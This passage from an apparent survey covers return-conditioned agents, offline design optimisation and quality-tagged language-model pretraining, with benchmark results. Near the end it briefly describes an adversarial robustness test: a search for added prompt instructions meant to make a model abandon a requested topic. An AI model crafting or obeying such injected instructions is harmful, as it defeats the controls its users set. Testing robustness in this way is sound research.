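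On the robot logs, the total for RvS rose from 523.7 with the best single fixed request to 587.6 with expectiles and 601.9 with quantiles. Most of this gain comes from adapting the request to each log, since choosing the best of the three fixed requests for each log would have given 587.2. But choosing them that way would have required testing them on the robot, which is often impractical, whereas the program finds a suitable request from the log alone.

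Increasing the setting from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the expectile total slightly, from 587.6 to 586.0, and raised the quantile total from 601.9 to 623.3. Most of the quantile gain came from two of the medium-replay logs, although Liu and colleagues describe the quantile version as not improving further at 0.999.

Applying the same idea to Decision Transformer raised the total only from 672.6 to 688.2. A small gain makes sense for a model that hardly uses the request. Adding value estimates to the training brought the total to about 764, a far larger gain than the one from a better-chosen request.

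### Checking the request against average results

Other remedies combine requests with value estimates, which average over good and bad luck. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) ask for the highest value the data support instead of the highest return. In the log with actions A and B, the average result is 10 for A and 5 for B, so the highest supported request is 10, and the agent picks A.

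They illustrate how this helps with stitching in a task where the agent has to reach a goal. One attempt goes from the start through a crossing to a dead end, and another goes from elsewhere through the same crossing to the goal. No recorded attempt goes from the start to the goal, so an ordinary request for the goal doesn't steer the network towards the crossing. A value estimate gives the move towards the crossing a one-half chance of reaching the goal, and other moves none. The agent then asks the network for a move with a one-half chance, and gets the move towards the crossing.

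Wang and colleagues add a second network, the critic, during training. It estimates the average return of each action the agent proposes, and training pushes the agent towards actions whose average matches the label. They argue that this also helps in environments without chance, because an agent can't repeat its own best actions perfectly. A risky manoeuvre that once earned a high total may usually fail when the agent tries to repeat it.

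Pei and colleagues check each action while the agent is running. Their program, Doctor, draws requests close to the one the user entered, generates a candidate action for each, and estimates the value of every candidate. It takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the user's request. The error in a single decision is at most the distance from the request to the nearest candidate's true value plus twice the largest error in the estimates. If the request exceeds every estimate, Doctor picks the candidate with the highest one.

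They also came close to running the experiment missing in chess. They removed the highest-scoring attempts from two medium-replay logs, one for a hopping robot and one for a walking robot, trained several models on the rest, and requested returns below and above the remaining maximum. Decision Transformer often missed its target where examples were scarce. Doctor stayed closest to the requested returns, and above the maximum it tended to choose the best of the actions it had generated. That is reasonable when the request can't be met, but it relies on the value estimates, so it doesn't show that a network can infer better play from the label alone.

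With two candidates, Doctor behaved much like an ordinary return-conditioned model, and its accuracy improved as the number rose to 300. On three logs from half-trained agents, removing the check raised the average error from 16.2 to 26.2, from 10.4 to 12.9, and from 12.0 to 28.6.

Yang and Zhang try to train the network so that requesting a higher return does not lead to a worse action. During training, their program, Q-Align DT, shifts the requested return up or down and compares the estimated values of the resulting actions. If a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value, the program adds a penalty. It also trains the value estimate with raised requests, so that the estimate covers better actions than those the log typically contains.

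The average gap between the requested and achieved scores was 9.0 points, compared with 21.4 for Decision Transformer. On HalfCheetah, the robot also ran faster when asked for a higher return, so Yang and Zhang could make it run at chosen speeds by converting each speed into a return. On a test where a perfect match scores 0, the agent averaged −142, compared with −765 for Decision Transformer trained on the same log.

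Each group reports benchmark totals for its method and for the model it started from. An agent that matched the expert on all nine logs would score about 900.

| Method | Starting model | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, highest supported return | RvS, best fixed request | 523.7 | 601.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, highest supported return | Decision Transformer | 672.6 | 688.2 |
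| Pei and colleagues, value check on each action | Decision Transformer | 676.8 | 769.7 |
| Yang and Zhang, penalty for misordered requests | Decision Transformer | 685.4 | 856.9 |

The tests differ in detail, so small differences between rows mean little. The largest gains come from methods that estimate the value of actions. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealised conditions, their agent, which uses such estimates, chooses the action with the highest estimated value as the requested score grows without limit. A request for a score of a million would then produce the same behaviour as any other very high request.

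Their HalfCheetah results fit this description. On the medium log, the agent scored 65.3, far above the 41.8 that plain imitation gets. The gap between the requested and achieved scores was 12.4 points, close to the 11.8 expected of an agent that followed every request exactly up to 65.3 and then levelled off.

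## Designs asked to beat every design on record

In offline model-based optimisation, a program receives a fixed table of designs and their measured scores, and has to propose a better design without testing any along the way. The designs might be drugs, DNA sequences, materials or robot bodies. Chemists and engineers want such programs because every real test means making the molecule or building the machine.

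Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) created the standard trials in *Design-Bench*. For each task they take a large collection of designs, remove the best ones, give the program only the rest and score what it proposes. In one task the program sees the lower-scoring half of the DNA sequences, and in another the lower-scoring four-fifths of the superconducting materials. This is close to the experiment that chess still lacks, because the program learns from the weaker examples and the researchers know how good the hidden ones are.

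Scores run from 0 for the worst design in the full collection to 1 for the best. The best superconductor in the collection works at up to 185 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and scores 1. The best one left in the training data works at up to 74 kelvin and scores 0.40. A proposal that scores 0.6 therefore beats every design in the training data but not every design on record.

A program can produce a design that scores higher than any in its data when the score is a sum of separate parts. Trabucco and colleagues illustrate this with the function −x² − y², which has its highest value, 0, at (0, 0). Designs at (0, 3) and (3, 0) both score −9. Taking x from the first and y from the second gives (0, 0), much as an agent can join the good halves of two attempts.

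### From a score to a design

The obvious approach is to train a network to predict a design's score, then adjust a design step by step to maximize the prediction. This search tends to end at designs that the network overrates. In a task to design the body of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Trabucco and colleagues started such a search from the 128 best designs in the training data, the best of which scored 0.565. After 200 steps, the best result scored 0.293.

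Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, train a network to produce a design from a score, the reverse of predicting a design's score. The network also takes random numbers as input, because many designs can have the same score. Kumar and Levine argue that a single number is much easier to keep within sensible limits than a design with hundreds of parts.

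Kumar and Levine use a second network, which predicts scores from designs, to help choose which score to request. Their program looks for the request whose design has the highest predicted score, provided that the prediction stays within a set distance of the request. If the request is 0.9 and the second network predicts 0.6 for the resulting design, the request is probably too high. This check can fail because both networks are trained on the same table and may make the same mistake.

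### One method step by step

*Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover, 2023) describes DDOM, a method that uses a diffusion model. This kind of model learns to remove noise from corrupted examples and can then turn pure noise into a new example in many small steps.

DDOM starts by sorting the training designs by score into 64 bins of equal width. Each bin gets the weight

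w = n/(n + K) × exp(−(best − m)/τ),

where n is the number of designs in the bin, m is the score at its midpoint, "best" is the highest score in the training data, K is 1 percent of the number of designs, and τ is 0.1. With 10,000 designs, K is 100, so the first factor is 0.9 for a bin of 900 designs and about 0.05 for a bin of five. The second factor is 0.37 for a bin 0.1 below the best score and 0.05 for one 0.3 below it. The formula favours high scores but prevents a handful of designs from dominating the training. On Ant, the weighting raised the result from 481 to 548 points, compared with 165 for the best training design.

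The network then trains on noisy versions of the designs, with each design's score as an input. In 15 percent of cases the program replaces the score with zero, so that the network also learns to produce designs without a requested score. At generation time, DDOM triples the difference between the network's outputs with and without the requested score. It generates 256 candidates, the benchmark scores them all, and the best one counts as the result.

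DDOM always requests the highest score in its training data. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues chose this rule after testing higher requests, including on a function of two variables with three equal peaks. In that test, they removed the top 10 percent of the training points and requested a range of scores. When the request roughly equalled the highest remaining score, the best of 256 proposals beat every remaining training point. Requests above or below that level gave lower scores for both the best and the average proposal.

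On the superconductors, the proposals' average score followed the requested score closely up to about the highest score in the data, and more loosely beyond it. Another test suggests that the request doesn't explain the whole gain. When Krishnamoorthy and colleagues added noise to the training scores that was as large as the best score, DDOM's best proposal fell from 103.6 to 79.4 kelvin, still above the data's best of 74. Scores that noisy are a poor guide to which materials are good, so part of the gain probably comes from making 256 attempts and keeping the best.

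### Asking for the best hidden score

*Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ManGO, a method that trains a diffusion model on designs and scores together, treating the score as one more part of the design. The model then generates a design and its score at the same time, with each influencing the other. The requested score is 1.0 on every task, although the highest training scores lie between 0.40 and 0.88.

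Zhou and colleagues report all the results below, giving the score of the best of 128 candidates for each method. D'Kitty is another four-legged robot, and the two TF Bind tasks ask for DNA sequences of 8 or 10 letters that bind strongly to a particular protein. Gradient ascent is the step-by-step search described above. CMA-ES also relies on a network that predicts scores, but it moves a group of candidates towards the highest predictions. Neither method takes a requested score as input.

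| Task | Best training design | Kumar and Levine | DDOM | ManGO | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.273 | 1.214 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.971 | 0.853 | 0.725 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.452 | 0.523 | 0.510 | 0.463 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.944 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.633 | 0.616 | 0.673 | 0.646 | 0.641 |

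The three conditional methods beat the best training design on every task, but none reached 1.0. ManGO closed 97 percent of the distance between the best training design and 1.0 on TF Bind 8 and 91 percent on Ant, but only about 20 percent on the superconductors, even though the request was the same. The only score above 1.0 came from CMA-ES on Ant, where results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.73.

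Gradient ascent, one of the simple methods, did better than DDOM and the method of Kumar and Levine on three of the five tasks. Its average rank among the 24 methods in the comparison was 13.6, against 16.6 for DDOM. In their own paper, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues had ranked DDOM first of eight methods and reported a score of 0.560 on the superconductor task, against 0.452 in the larger comparison. They scored 256 candidates where the larger comparison used 128, which could account for some of the difference. Their figures for drug molecules conflict, with DDOM ahead of the best training molecule in the rescaled scores (0.633 against 0.605) but behind it in the raw ones (387,950 against 443,000).

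Someone with a real design problem wouldn't know the best hidden score, so Zhou and colleagues also varied the requested score. On Ant, the best of 128 candidates stopped depending on the request once the request passed about 0.7, not far above the training maximum of 0.565. A single candidate did best with requests near 1.0. On the function with three peaks, ManGO's proposals stayed within the range of the training scores without a request and went beyond it with one. Here the request itself improved the output, at least for a smooth function of two variables.

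### One candidate or the best of many

Scoring a method by the best of its 128 candidates makes sense only if someone will test all 128. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so a varied batch can contain a record-breaking design even if its typical design is mediocre.

Trabucco and colleagues also report the median candidate's score. For Kumar and Levine's method, it was 0.421 on TF Bind 8, where the best training design scored 0.439, and 0.336 on the superconductors, where the best scored 0.400. The median candidate was level with the best training design on TF Bind 10 and D'Kitty, and clearly ahead only on Ant, at 0.618 against 0.565. A typical design from this model is about as good as the best in its data, and most of the improvement in the published scores depends on testing a large batch.

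### What the scorers can measure

On three of the five tasks in the table, no proposal can score above 1.0. For the DNA tasks, Trabucco and colleagues look up each proposal's score in a table of measurements for every possible sequence, so 1.0 is the score of the best possible sequence. For the superconductors, they use a random forest, which predicts a score by averaging the recorded scores of similar designs. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so even a material better than any on record would score at most 1.0. The robot tasks, which run a physics simulation of each proposal, can give scores above 1.0, but the conditional models scored below 1.0 on them.

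The random forest learned from both the hidden and the visible superconductors, and its ranking of materials it had not seen correlated well with the measurements (0.92). But those materials were ordinary, and a design program searches for unusual ones. Trabucco and colleagues accept that their scorers may be inaccurate, but argue that making and measuring every proposal would be too slow for a benchmark. Krishnamoorthy and colleagues dropped another of the benchmark's tasks, which involves the controller of a hopping robot, because the recorded scores didn't match the simulator's scores for the same designs.

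In *Overconfident Oracles* (2024), Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues examined scorers of this kind on two tasks that Trabucco and colleagues had considered and rejected: designing a fluorescent protein, and designing a stretch of 50 DNA letters that makes a cell produce more of a protein. They trained the same scorer five times, changing only the random seed, and used each version to rank 12 design methods. On the protein task, three different methods came first, depending on the seed. Kumar and Levine's method ranked first under three of the scorers, third under another and fifth under the last.

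The scorers were also wrong about designs unlike their data. One of them scored a DNA sequence of all A's at 0.78 and a sequence of all T's at 0.86, although the best measured sequence scored 0.73. To check the errors against real measurements, Surana and colleagues trained a similar scorer on 1 percent of the TF Bind 8 table. Its errors were largest for the very best and very worst sequences, so such a scorer is least reliable on the kind of design that a request for a record score is meant to produce.

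Two conditional methods show how this can distort a ranking. BootGen, which also generates sequences for a requested score, came first on the DNA task under all five scorers, but fewer than 30 percent of its sequences had ordinary biological properties, such as a normal balance of the four letters. Kumar and Levine's method came ninth or tenth, although more than 90 percent of its sequences had those properties.

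### Improvement against distance from the data

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, worked out how the benefit of a higher request compares with the errors it causes. They consider a large collection of designs, only a few of which have measured scores. A network learns from these few and estimates scores for the rest, and a diffusion model then trains on all the designs with the estimated scores as labels. If someone requests the score a, the theorem limits how far the average true score of the output falls short of it:

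a − average true score ≤ E_label + E_model + E_invalid.

E_label is the error that comes from the estimated scores. If the first network overrates some kind of design, the diffusion model learns to link that kind with high scores and generates it when asked for a high score. This error shrinks as the number of measured designs grows, and it increases with the requested score.

E_model is the error of the diffusion model among valid designs. It is the difference in average true score between the designs that really go with the label a and those the model generates for it. In the simplest case its size is proportional to

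max(a, d) × a / n^(1/6),

where n is the number of designs without measured scores and d is the number of independent ways in which valid designs can vary. As long as a is below d, doubling the request doubles the error. Above d, doubling the request quadruples it. More data help slowly, since halving the error takes 64 times as many designs.

E_invalid is the penalty for output that is no longer a valid design, such as a protein that falls apart. Yuan and colleagues treat the valid designs as a flat surface within a much larger space, and the penalty grows as the output moves away from that surface.

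An invented example shows why a moderate request is best. Suppose the total shortfall from requesting a score of *a* is at most 0.02 × *a*². A request for 10 then guarantees an average score of at least 8, and a request for 25 guarantees 12.5. But a request for 40 guarantees only 8, and a request for 50 guarantees 0. The actual averages could be higher than these minimums.

The theorem still gives a guarantee when the requested score is above the best on record, while the one Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved for agents does not. This is because Yuan and colleagues assume that the true score rises in a straight line along the surface of valid designs, and that the designs follow a bell curve, which has no upper end. Every score is then possible, and the right way to continue the trend is known in advance. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for real designs. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion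 Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) derives a similar limit on the shortfall without a separate network for estimating scores, and the shortfall again depends on how far the requested designs lie from the recorded ones.

Yuan and colleagues simulated designs with 64 measurements that could vary in 16 ways. As predicted, the average score rose almost in step with the requested score at first, then fell as the request went higher and the output left the surface of valid designs. They also tested an image generator, using an artificial score that happened to favour colourful scenes. As they requested higher scores, their trained network predicted higher scores for the images, but the gap between the predicted and true scores widened.

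Leaving the data is risky, but improvement is impossible without it. Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, proved this for designs with several competing goals, such as a motor that should be both light and powerful. The ideal designs are those that can't improve on one goal without losing on another. Holly and colleagues showed that

distance of the output from the ideal ≥ distance of the data from the ideal − distance of the output from the data.

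If the output has the same spread of scores as the data, the last term is zero and the output is no closer to the ideal than the data were.

They then removed the best designs from several artificial tasks, 10,000 at a time, and trained on samples of what was left. As the ideal designs became more remote, evolutionary search, guided by a network that predicts scores, moved further from the data, from a distance of 0.67 to 0.94 on their measure. Generative models showed saturation in this setting, starting at the same distance but ending slightly closer to the data, at 0.59. The generative models' error rose from 0.33 to 0.46, while that of evolutionary search rose from 0.11 to 0.17.

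Several newer methods add a network that predicts scores, much as the most successful robot agents use value estimates. In *Robust Guided Diffusion for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Chen, Beckham and colleagues (2024) argue that a diffusion model given only a requested score has too little guidance beyond its training data, and they use such a network to steer it. In *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model to predict the range of scores a design might have, instead of generating designs from scores. They make its predictions more cautious for designs far from any recorded one. An evolutionary search then looks for designs that score well even on a pessimistic prediction.

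*ROOT* (2025) trains a network to improve designs instead of asking a model for one that beats the record. It fits smooth statistical models to the recorded designs, draws pairs of low-scoring and high-scoring designs from those models, and trains the network to turn the low-scoring design in each pair into the high-scoring one. The network then tries to improve the best recorded designs in the same way. Ousherovitch and Wang similarly train a network on the differences between known cases, and both methods assume that changes that helped weaker cases will also help the best ones. The high-scoring designs in *ROOT*'s pairs are also guesses by the statistical models, so any mistake in those models carries over to the proposed designs.

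## Quality tags in language-model training

A laboratory or a simulator can score a design, but most text comes without a score, so developers who want to train a language model on quality labels have to grade the text first, usually with a second model. They put each document's grade in front of it as a tag and train the language model to predict the next word as usual. When they want good writing, they put the top grade in front of the prompt.

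Without a tag, a language model has to infer from the text so far how good the document is, and its prediction averages over the possibilities:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(g | text) p(next word | text, g),

where g runs over the grades. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the prediction this way for text that could come from Wikipedia or Reddit. A tag states g, which leaves a single term of the sum.

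In an invented example, 10 percent of the documents about some kind of problem carry the top grade. Sixty percent of these give the right answer, compared with 20 percent of the rest. An ordinary model that imitates all the documents is right 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 24 percent of the time. A model trained on the same documents with grade tags is right 60 percent of the time when asked for the top grade, because it then imitates only the top-graded documents. This calculation doesn't predict how accurate the model would be if asked for a grade that no document carries.

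### Tags for good and bad text

CTRL, a language model that Keskar and colleagues released in 2019, was trained on texts with control codes in front of them. Castillo and colleagues describe codes that came from the structure of the data, such as a page's web address or the Reddit forum where a post appeared. These codes let users control style and source, but they did not mark quality. Quark, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2022, came closer to quality tags by using tokens that stand for a reward. They applied it to reducing toxic text.

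Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used tags from the start of training. They trained small, 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, avoid leaking personal information, and write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, which was tagged "good" or "bad" depending on whether its score passed a threshold. Tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents.

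With ordinary training, the toxicity classifier gave the model's output an average score of 0.0141, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. When the researchers requested "good" text from the tagged model, the average was 0.0011, about 13 times lower. The score kept falling throughout training. Starting the tags late reduced the benefit. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth.

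Korbak and colleagues measured the absence of a fault, so their result is limited as evidence about quality. Most sentences on the web are not toxic, so asking for "good" text means asking for ordinary text without the worst part. The classifier that supplied the tags also graded the output. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, the code model trained with tags solved fewer problems than the model with ordinary training. Its "good" tag described the code's layout, not whether the code worked.

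### Five grades from a judge model

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) graded text for general quality and tested whether this made the model more capable. Their judge, an existing Alibaba language model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated each document from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and density of facts, and efficiency. It then gave an overall score on the same scale and a critique of one or two sentences. The overall score became one of five tags: low, medium-low, medium, medium-high or high. The tags were ordinary words, so the model needed no new tokens.

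In one experiment, researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on Dolmino, a mixture of about 106 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. They added quality tags to only two collections, one of mathematics and one of code, which supplied about 22 percent of the training tokens. The average score over eight benchmarks was 43.1 with ordinary training and 48.7 with tags.

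Most of the gain came from the subjects with tags. Scores rose from 35.8 to 50.2 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 42.2 to 53.9 on the competition problems in MATH. The two code benchmarks gained 4.9 and 8.2 points. Of the four general benchmarks, two gained between 2 and 5 points, one barely changed and one fell by 2 points. Cui and colleagues also tried the grades as prompts for the ordinary model and used its best result as the baseline, so the comparison isolates the effect of training. They don't report which grade they requested to get the 48.7.

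They do report the score for each grade in a second experiment. The model first trained on 95 billion tokens without tags, then made one pass through the same mixture, with tags again on only the two collections.

| Grade requested | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
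| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

MBPP is another set of short programming problems. The average rises with the grade up to medium-high and then drops by 1.4 points. An ordinary model trained on the same mixture also scored 46.8, so asking for the lowest grade worked about as well as using no tags.

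On MBPP, however, the low tag gave a score 9.4 points higher than no tag. A plausible reason is that only the mathematics and code collections had tags, so any tag, even "low", marked the text as coming from one of them, much as a website's name would. On GSM8K the low tag lowered the score by 9.7 points, so the grade itself mattered there. The total gain from tags probably comes partly from the grade and partly from identifying the source.

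Models trained with tags also needed less computation to reach a given score, up to 2.8 times less on some benchmarks, even counting the judge's computation. The results were less clear for models already trained on much more text. Cui and colleagues took a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens and trained it further on code. It scored 70.0 on HumanEval with tags, about ten points more than without them. Further training on mathematics lowered the same model's GSM8K score from 92.1 to 87.5 with tags and to 78.3 without them.

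### Why the top grade was not the best request

One possible explanation is that top-graded documents are scarce. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues trained the model further on a single collection, either mathematics or code, with every document tagged. Only about 3.5 percent of the documents in the code collection had the top grade, and the model scored 36.0 on HumanEval when asked for that grade, compared with 44.8 when asked for medium-low. Chess models have the same difficulty near the top of their label range, where games are rare.

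Another explanation is that the judge rewarded the wrong things. None of its five criteria covers whether a program runs. Cui and colleagues suspect that their judge mistook conventional code for good code, and they found that the top-graded documents were more templated and narrower in style. In several of the representative critiques for a 4, the judge praises the code as expert work and then marks it down because it doesn't teach the reader anything.

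How the generated programs fail helps to distinguish these explanations. Cui and colleagues ran 20 programs per problem and sorted them by result. The table shows the percentages for the best and the highest grade.

| Result | HumanEval, medium-low | HumanEval, high | MBPP, medium-low | MBPP, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 44.8 | 36.0 | 60.5 | 50.3 |
| Gave a wrong answer | 45.2 | 45.5 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
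| Used an undefined name | 3.1 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Failed to import a library | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 11.7 |

Wrong answers were about as common at the top grade as at medium-low, or slightly rarer. The whole loss came from programs that crashed. On HumanEval, undefined names account for 9.1 points, slightly more than the 8.8-point gap in programs that passed. On MBPP, undefined names and failed imports together account for 11.3 points, against a gap of 10.2. (A program that crashes never gets as far as a wrong answer, so some of the crashed programs may have been wrong as well.)

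On MBPP, programs at the top grade were also longer, averaging 1,474 characters compared with 915 at medium-low, and had more branches and loops. Cui and colleagues conclude that high grades push the model towards importing libraries that the test environment doesn't have. Such code may be good in a large project, but a benchmark of ten-line functions penalises it, so part of the drop reflects a mismatch between the grade and the test rather than worse programming. Undefined names are harder to explain this way, because they are errors in any setting.

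In mathematics too, the best grade to request may depend on the test. One geometry exercise in the training data is accurate and concise and got 5 for efficiency, but its overall grade was only 3 because the content was basic. A clear solution to a school word problem would probably get a similar grade. If so, requesting "high" steers the model towards advanced material, which GSM8K does not test. The evidence is mixed. The model trained further on mathematics alone did best on GSM8K when asked for "medium", scoring 52.1 against 49.4 for "high", but in the earlier table the best GSM8K score came from requesting "high".

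That disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on the exact peak. The average lead of medium-high over high comes from two benchmarks, MATH and HumanEval, and in the mathematics-only experiment the two grades scored within half a point of each other on both tests. The results support the weaker claim that the benefit levels off somewhere in the upper grades and can reverse for code.

The MBPP scores should also be read with caution, because Cui and colleagues changed the test. MBPP's tests call each function by a fixed name, but the tagged model tended to use longer, more professional names, such as one that spells out "calculate triangular prism volume" where the test expected "find_Volume". With the high tag, 58 percent of its programs had the wrong name, compared with 4 percent without a tag, and its score fell from 49.6 to 21.8. When the researchers supplied the function's first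 line in the prompt, the model scored 59.4 with the high tag and 52.1 without a tag.

Their correction is reasonable, since a function's name has little to do with whether it works. But this is a clear case of a tag changing a surface sign of quality. The low tag lowered the score on the original test by almost the same amount, to 25.3, which again suggests that any tag brought in the style of the tagged collections.

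### A rating for documents

Tags helped less when all the data were already good. Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned models on three sets of worked answers and conversations, and the average gain from tags was between 0.8 and 1.7 points. They attribute the small gains to careful selection, which leaves little difference in quality between documents. The rating label in Li and Jiang's chess network also depended on differences in quality within the training data.

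For one of these sets, the researchers replaced the judge's scores with comparisons. Each document took part in seven comparisons, in which the judge saw two documents and chose the one that would be more valuable for teaching a model to reason. The instructions now put correctness first. From the results they computed a strength γ for each document, such that

probability that A beats B = exp(γA) / (exp(γA) + exp(γB)).

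This is the Elo formula in different units, with γ equal to the rating times ln(10)/400. The average rose from 45.4 with the original grades to 46.1, compared with 43.7 for ordinary training. We can't tell from this improvement why top grades give disappointing results, because the new procedure changed both the judge's criteria and the number of documents with each grade, with the top 15 percent now graded high.

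A strength computed this way has no upper limit, like a chess rating. If a model received the number itself, a user could request one higher than the strongest document's. Cui and colleagues sorted the strengths into the same five grades, so that option isn't available in their model.

### Critiques in place of grades

The judge also wrote a critique of each document, and in some experiments Cui and colleagues put the critique before the text instead of the grade. To ask for good output, they began the prompt with a similarly worded critique that praised a document. On the Dolmino mixture, this raised the average from 53.1 to 55.7. The GSM8K score rose 18.3 points and the MATH score fell 5.1.

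Part of that result comes from choosing the prompt. The researchers wrote 50 critiques with the help of a coding agent, tried them all on the benchmarks and kept the best one. When they did the same for the ordinary model, which had not trained on critiques, its average rose from 46.8 to 49.6. Its MATH score rose from 39.6 to 48.7, higher than the 46.5 of the model trained with critiques. A fair measure of what training on critiques added therefore compares that model's average of 55.7 with the ordinary model's 49.6. Both averages are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the prompts using the same questions on which they report scores.

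### Tagging or discarding

Developers who can grade documents could also discard the bad ones. Korbak and colleagues compared this filtering with tagging. They trained the filtered model only on documents above a threshold, repeated until it had processed as many tokens as the other models. Filtering was the best method for code style and at least second-best on the other tasks. On personal information and code style, though, it moved the model further from a strong reference model than any other method did, which they interpret as a loss of general ability. Tagging kept that loss small on all three tasks. On HumanEval, however, only the filtered model matched ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts at a problem.

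Cui and colleagues tested filtering on the mathematics collection. They trained models on documents with only the top grade, the top two grades, or the top three, for one to eight passes through the data. At equal computation, the models also trained on lower grades did better on GSM8K and MATH, and their lead grew with further training. The model trained only on top-graded text started to get worse after about 10^21 arithmetic operations.

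Cui and colleagues count six operations per parameter for each training token, so 10^21 operations correspond to about 22 billion tokens for a model of this size, or somewhat fewer once the judge's computation is included. The whole mathematics collection has only 5.9 billion tokens. By the time its scores fell, the model had trained on the top-graded documents several times, and Cui and colleagues think it was overfitting, or learning the details of those particular documents at the expense of new problems.

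Every document in this comparison had its tag, but the top-grade model's tags were all the same, so they carried no information and its training amounted to plain filtering. None of the three models was trained on the two lowest grades. The experiment therefore supports keeping the second and third grades, but it doesn't test whether the worst text is worth keeping too. Li and Jiang's chess network, which needed the games of weak players, gives some reason to think it is.

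### Labels that name the source

Gao and colleagues labeled training text with the name of its website rather than a quality grade. They called their method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". They used the labels for the first 90 percent of training and plain text for the last 10 percent, the cooldown, so that the model would also work without a label. A model trained with website names throughout scored 28.8 on the harder ARC science questions when the prompt had no name, compared with 42.7 for ordinary training.

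With the cooldown, a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Selecting the best 70 percent of documents with a quality classifier gave an average of 56.0, although the pool had already been filtered once with the same classifier.

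A site's name can also steer the finished model. On common-sense questions without worked examples, the model scored 54.7 with no name, 60.9 with the name of a trivia site, and 53.6 with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Nobody had graded these sites, so the model learned from the text which kind of writing goes with which site.

Replacing the names with meaningless codes worked too, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Quality grades also group documents, which is consistent with even the low tag producing gains. Grades rank those groups from worse to better as well, but a model trained on five separate tags does not necessarily use that ranking.

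Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied when such labels fail in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They generated artificial text from 32 grammars, which are systems of rules for building sequences. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined the grammar. The label revealed none, one, three or all five of these choices. In training, half of the sequences had the label and half had blanks in its place.

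Training with labels lowered the error in predicting the next symbol only when the model also received the label at test time. Without it, models trained with and without labels did equally well on average. But a weakness not visible in the average appeared when the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sequence and checked whether it could finish it according to the rules.

| Choices revealed in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given |
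|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model trained with full labels had not learned to recognise the grammar from a few symbols, but it caught up when given a longer beginning. In terms of the sum at the start of this section, the label made the model better at the term for each category but worse at estimating which category applied.

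Quality tags could have the same side effect. A model trained with grades but used without one might be less responsive to cues in a prompt that call for careful work. Cui and colleagues found mixed results when they left out the tag. The model trained on tagged mathematics scored lower than the ordinary one on MATH (35.2 against 38.9) but higher on GSM8K (48.2 against 43.9).

### Hundreds of learned features

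A developer who labels text with grades or website names must choose one kind of label before training starts. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this by labelling text with features learned by a sparse autoencoder. This network breaks down a language model's internal signals into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. From 65,536 features they kept the clear ones and merged near-duplicates, which left 844 units with descriptions in plain English.

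Their model, Mancelle-3B, has 3 billion parameters and reads the labels through a separate part of the network, so the text can't alter them. Each stretch of about 256 tokens has its own list of present and absent units. The researchers also joined unrelated passages at 15 percent of the boundaries between stretches, so the earlier text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

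Tags in the prompt compete with the rest of the prompt, a weakness that the separate channel addresses. Korbak and colleagues note that a model given badly written code tends to continue it badly. Castillo and colleagues had another model search for added instructions that would make their model drop a requested topic. Their model kept 92 percent of its topic score, while two comparable models that received the topic in the prompt kept 26 and 19 percent.

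They also varied the strength of the request, which is the closest any of these studies comes to asking for more than the training data contain. They multiplied the signal for a topic by a factor between 0 and 6, and a judge model rated how much the reply was about the topic on a scale from 0 to 2. The second row of the table combines the judge's ratings for fluency and for following the instruction.

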